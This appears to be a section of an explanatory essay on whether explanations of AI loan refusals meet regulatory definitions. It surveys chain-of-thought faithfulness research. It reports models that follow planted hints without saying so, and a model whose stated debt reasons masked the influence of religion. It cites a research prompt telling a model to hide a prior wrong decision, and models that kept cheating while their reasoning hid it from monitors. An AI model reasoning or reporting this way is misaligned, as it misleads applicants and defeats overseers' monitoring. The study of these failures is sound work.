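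That seems to conflict with the CSET review, in which 88% of papers included a case study, but the two reviews covered different kinds of work. Researchers presenting a new explainable system have to show that it does something, while a hospital team that adds SHAP to a disease model may regard the explanation as finished. A bank that buys an explanation tool is more like the hospital team. But Mainali and Weber included only free-to-read papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME, and one person judged them all. Like the other reviews, theirs covers published research, so it can't show how many companies test explanations without publishing the results.

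### Whether precise requirements invite box-ticking

A bank with precise requirements might try to pass the tests and forget their purpose. It could adjust its letters to suit the 59 cases in the sample, or recruit 20 borrowers who work in finance. Its letters could pass every check in the table without telling applicants how much debt to pay off, because no row requires this. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that making explainability a compliance deliverable can reassure people without making a system safer, as could a high score for an explanation method under the EU AI Act.

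But vague requirements already lead to box-ticking, and their boxes are easier to tick. In those 119 papers, running some free software was enough to call a model explainable. Hosea Siu, who worked on the study with Suh, complains in an MIT Lincoln Laboratory article that researchers rely on "loosely defined criteria to signal explainability", such as presenting outputs in ordinary language. When a requirement contains a number, people can at least argue about the number. A consumer group could object that 5% is too many misleading letters, but would have nothing specific to challenge in "the system shall be explainable".

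The bank can also make its tests harder to game. Someone outside the development team could choose the letters and the readers after the software is finished. The bank could also write down the goal of each requirement, as Leue and colleagues suggest, and test whether the letters achieve it. For instance, if the goal is to help applicants find mistakes, the tester could give volunteers an invented financial history and a refusal letter with one wrong figure. If most of them miss the error, the requirement needs rewriting, even if the letter passed every other test.

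## Whether a language model's account of its reasoning is an explanation

The bank could also use a language model, a large neural network that generates text, to both decide on the application and explain the decision. Suppose the model refuses the loan and writes: "We could not approve your loan because your card debt is high for your income and you have been in your job for only eight months." The applicant can understand this without help. If the bank lets her reply, she can also ask why it approved her brother, which few explanation systems allow. But the model could write an equally fluent letter even if card debt had nothing to do with the refusal.

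Such a letter fares well under definitions based on whether people understand an explanation. Nobody can tell from the letter alone whether it is accurate, so it may or may not meet definitions that require accuracy.

### Three accounts of one refusal

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. For the loan, the steps might compare the applicant's debts with her income and then consider her job history. These steps can affect the decision, because the model generates each new word from everything written so far. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this applies only to systems that use written steps to reason. In other systems, steps generated to accompany the output play no part in producing it.

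If a model refuses someone and she asks why, its answer is an after-the-fact account. So is a refusal letter that the model writes after deciding. Each is new text, and nothing ensures that it matches the calculation behind the decision.

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers analyse the calculation itself. They look for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as high debt, then suppress or alter those patterns to see whether the output changes.

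A model's account of its reasoning can differ from what happened inside the network, even for a simple sum. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found some features that worked like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others that calculated the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, but didn't mention the lookup table.

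Internal analysis is not yet a practical way for most lenders to check a letter like the bank's. According to Barez and colleagues, the detailed methods are hard to apply to large models, the less demanding ones give only coarse results, and even experts can struggle to interpret them. Altering one pattern can also affect other parts of the network. The findings would be much more useful to an engineer than to an applicant, while roughly the reverse is true of the letter.

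Some researchers turn a model's internal activity into prose, then test the prose by checking whether the original activity can be reconstructed from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can pass this test by identifying the activity without explaining it.

### Testing whether the reasoning matches the answer

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for written reasoning to be faithful:

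- **Causal relevance:** changing a step can change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the stated steps and not from something else.
- **Completeness:** the steps include every critical cause.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards of reasoning.

The fourth condition is debatable, and they are inconsistent about it, first saying it is not strictly required and then saying all four are jointly necessary. If the bank's model reasons badly, a faithful account should show the bad reasoning.

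In the most common test of completeness, researchers plant a cause for the model's answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's examples so that the right answer always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models did not mention the ordering and gave other reasons for the answer they had chosen.

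Later experiments used models trained to reason at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*. The models often followed the hints, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a similar test by James Chua and Owain Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length.

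The same model scored 39% in one experiment and 59% in another, so the percentages depend heavily on the hints and on who judges the answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans report that rewording the instructions to their judge, another language model, changed the rates for all the models by similar amounts. Their comparison between models is therefore more reliable than any one model's rate, and it is evidence that training in reasoning makes models more faithful. They also tested only one planted cue at a time, and a model that mentions the cue may still leave out other influences on its answer.

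In one case, researchers compared a model's written steps with what happened inside the network. They gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but analysis of its computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to choose an intermediate value that would lead to that answer.

Other experiments edit the reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. This suggests the step had little effect, but a network often has several ways to compute the same answer and can use another when one is removed. A changed answer is also hard to interpret, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and that alone could change the answer.

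The applicant would usually see only the letter, not the reasoning, which may make the problem worse. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models often acknowledged hints in their reasoning but left them out of their visible answers. The comparison counted keywords, so it shows the direction of the gap better than its size. The finding still gives the bank a reason to keep the reasoning on file.

Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about this kind of reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025, and 21.7% relied on the reasoning being faithful. Among the papers on law and finance, 3 of 13 did. A person independently classified 100 of the papers on a five-level scale and came within one level of GPT-4o on 80% of them, so the 21.7% figure is approximate.

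### Loan applications with one detail changed

The experiment closest to the refused loan is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told seven language models to act as loan officers and approve or reject 2,500 synthetic applications. Another model read a few of the applications and suggested details that might sway a decision. Software then produced two versions of each application that differed in one such detail.

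The paper reported a detail if it significantly changed the approval rate but the models gave it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

| Detail | Models affected | Effect on approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant is a woman | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher |
| Good English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 points higher |
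| Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 points higher |
| Ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 points higher |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points higher |

In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other, though they differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning for both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as decisive in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. A single pair could be chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently on another run, but the pattern across 2,500 pairs is much less likely to be chance.

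The debt ratio cited in the rejection may have been a real weakness that made the application borderline. But an applicant who differed only in religion was approved, and US lenders may not take religion into account. A letter about debt would hide the role of religion from the applicant and from anyone who read only her file.

The effects are small, and about a third of those found across the study's three tasks have confidence intervals that include zero. The models date from 2025, and the software may sometimes have changed more than the intended detail. It could also miss influences that nobody thought to suggest. But when the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain details, their method detected 85% of the cases.

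### When a separate system makes the decision

A bank might prefer to keep its scoring network and use the language model only to turn SHAP values into a letter. A tester can then check the letter more easily, by comparing it with those values. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for an applicant in the German credit data. It gives her risk of default as 70%, against a limit of 25%, and gives the length of the loan as the main reason. Every value, sign and ranking in the letter matches the SHAP results.

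The letter also advises her to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally closer to 18 months. SHAP values don't show whether that would be enough for approval, so this advice could be wrong even though it passed every check.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found a cruder error. They gave a language model the four factors that mattered most for an applicant, along with whether each raised or lowered the risk. The model described three of them as raising the risk when they had lowered it. This was a single case with a very small, dated model, so it is weak evidence about current ones. They suggest checking the text after the model has written it instead of relying on careful instructions, which is sensible for a model of any size.

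Even a letter that matches its SHAP values perfectly has the same weaknesses as those values. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 points to her risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit checks add 2.5. A version of SHAP splits the 4 points equally, giving credit history and card use 2 each, so a letter with two reasons names the missed payments and the credit checks. Correcting the card use alone would lower her score by 4 points, more than correcting either named factor. If the bank had recorded her card use incorrectly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

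Fixed rules can cause a similar problem. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals by rule-based systems, including US benefit programmes. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and already owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to bar them, but the explanation mentioned only the assets. It was true, but the system would still have refused the family if they had reduced their assets and reapplied.

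When a refusal had several causes and the explanation fully covered at least one of them, the explanation had this defect 37% of the time. The strongest models did much better, pointing to facts that could reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of refusals with several causes. Language models used as judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether its reasons were correct, but a strong judge noticed the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A bank with separate limits on card debt and time in a job should therefore ask both questions when it tests its letters.

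### Which definitions the letter would satisfy

The table uses the earlier example of the bank whose language model makes the decision and writes the letter. As before, the verdicts are interpretations of each text's wording, not official rulings.

| Text | What a clear, specific letter achieves | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Seems to help her understand the outcome | Whether what she now believes about it is true |
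| NIST IR 8312, first principle only | Meets it | Nothing |
| NIST IR 8312, all four principles | Probably meets the first two | Accuracy, and whether the model was within its limits |
| NIST IR 8367, by Broniatowski | Resembles an interpretation more than an explanation | How the model produced the refusal |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | May meet it, if a justification counts as a reason | Whether the stated grounds caused the refusal, if it doesn't |
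| IEEE 7001, draft | Accessible to non-experts | Honesty and relevance to the causes |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Concise and intelligible | Whether it describes the principles "actually applied" |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Clear | Whether an inaccurate account can be "meaningful" |
| Regulation B | Specific | Whether these were the principal factors |

The letter does best on form and worst on accuracy, while a printout of the network's parameters does the opposite. Adding the model's written reasoning to the file wouldn't fill in the last column, because that reasoning would need checking too.

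Of the legal tests, Regulation B is the hardest to satisfy with an explanation that is merely plausible. Shanklin and colleagues read its official commentary as requiring reasons that are faithful to the lender's model. They were writing about scoring models, but the commentary's standard applies to the reasons themselves, so it should hold even if a language model wrote them. Colorado's August draft suggests the same standard. Under either text, a bank would need evidence beyond the letter itself that the stated reasons are faithful to its model.

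The instructions a bank gives its model can add to the risk. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes a research prompt for a model that has got a loan decision wrong. The prompt tells the model to decide again and write to the applicant in a polite, encouraging tone, without revealing that this is a second attempt. If a bank used a prompt like this with real customers, the letter could hide the first, wrong decision from an applicant who would want to know about it.

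### Written reasoning as partial evidence

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiments set the wrong standard. In their view, prose has to compress the computation of a whole network, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Letting the models do more computation also made them much more likely to mention the hints.

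That is a fair objection to treating every omission as a deception. Regulation B doesn't require a complete account either, only the principal reasons. Barez and colleagues similarly require only the critical causes. Leaving out how long the applicant has lived at her address may be harmless, but leaving out her religion would not be if it decided the case.

Written reasoning is also more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer when the task is too hard to do without it. A long plan, for example, is difficult to carry out without writing down the steps. This is less reassuring for lending, because a model may well be able to decide on a short loan application without writing anything down. Better answers with written steps don't prove that the model relied on their content, because researchers have also improved models' answers by adding meaningless filler such as rows of dots.

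The strongest argument for written reasoning is its use in monitoring, where the aim is to notice when an AI system does something wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. One revealing sentence can be enough for a monitor. If the bank's model wrote that an applicant's name suggested a certain ethnicity, an examiner would know what to investigate, even if the rest of the reasoning was unreliable. The applicant needs more than one such sentence, because she has to know which reasons mattered most.

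An admission of misconduct in a model's written reasoning proves much more than the absence of one. Baker and colleagues found that written reasoning could expose models that were cheating on their tasks. But when they rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless, the models learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A bank that trained its model to write reasoning its compliance staff approved of might get the same result.

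This evidence may also weaken. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make advanced systems monitorable are declining, some faster than they expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, though the study relied on indirect measures.

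People also give reasons that aren't the real ones. A loan officer may sincerely blame card debt for a refusal that had more to do with a bad first impression. It's fair to expect more of a language model, because the bank can have it decide the same case hundreds of times with one fact changed, which it can't do with an officer. The bank can therefore use the accuracy check for refusal letters here too, if it counts how often the model approves the altered copies instead of comparing scores.
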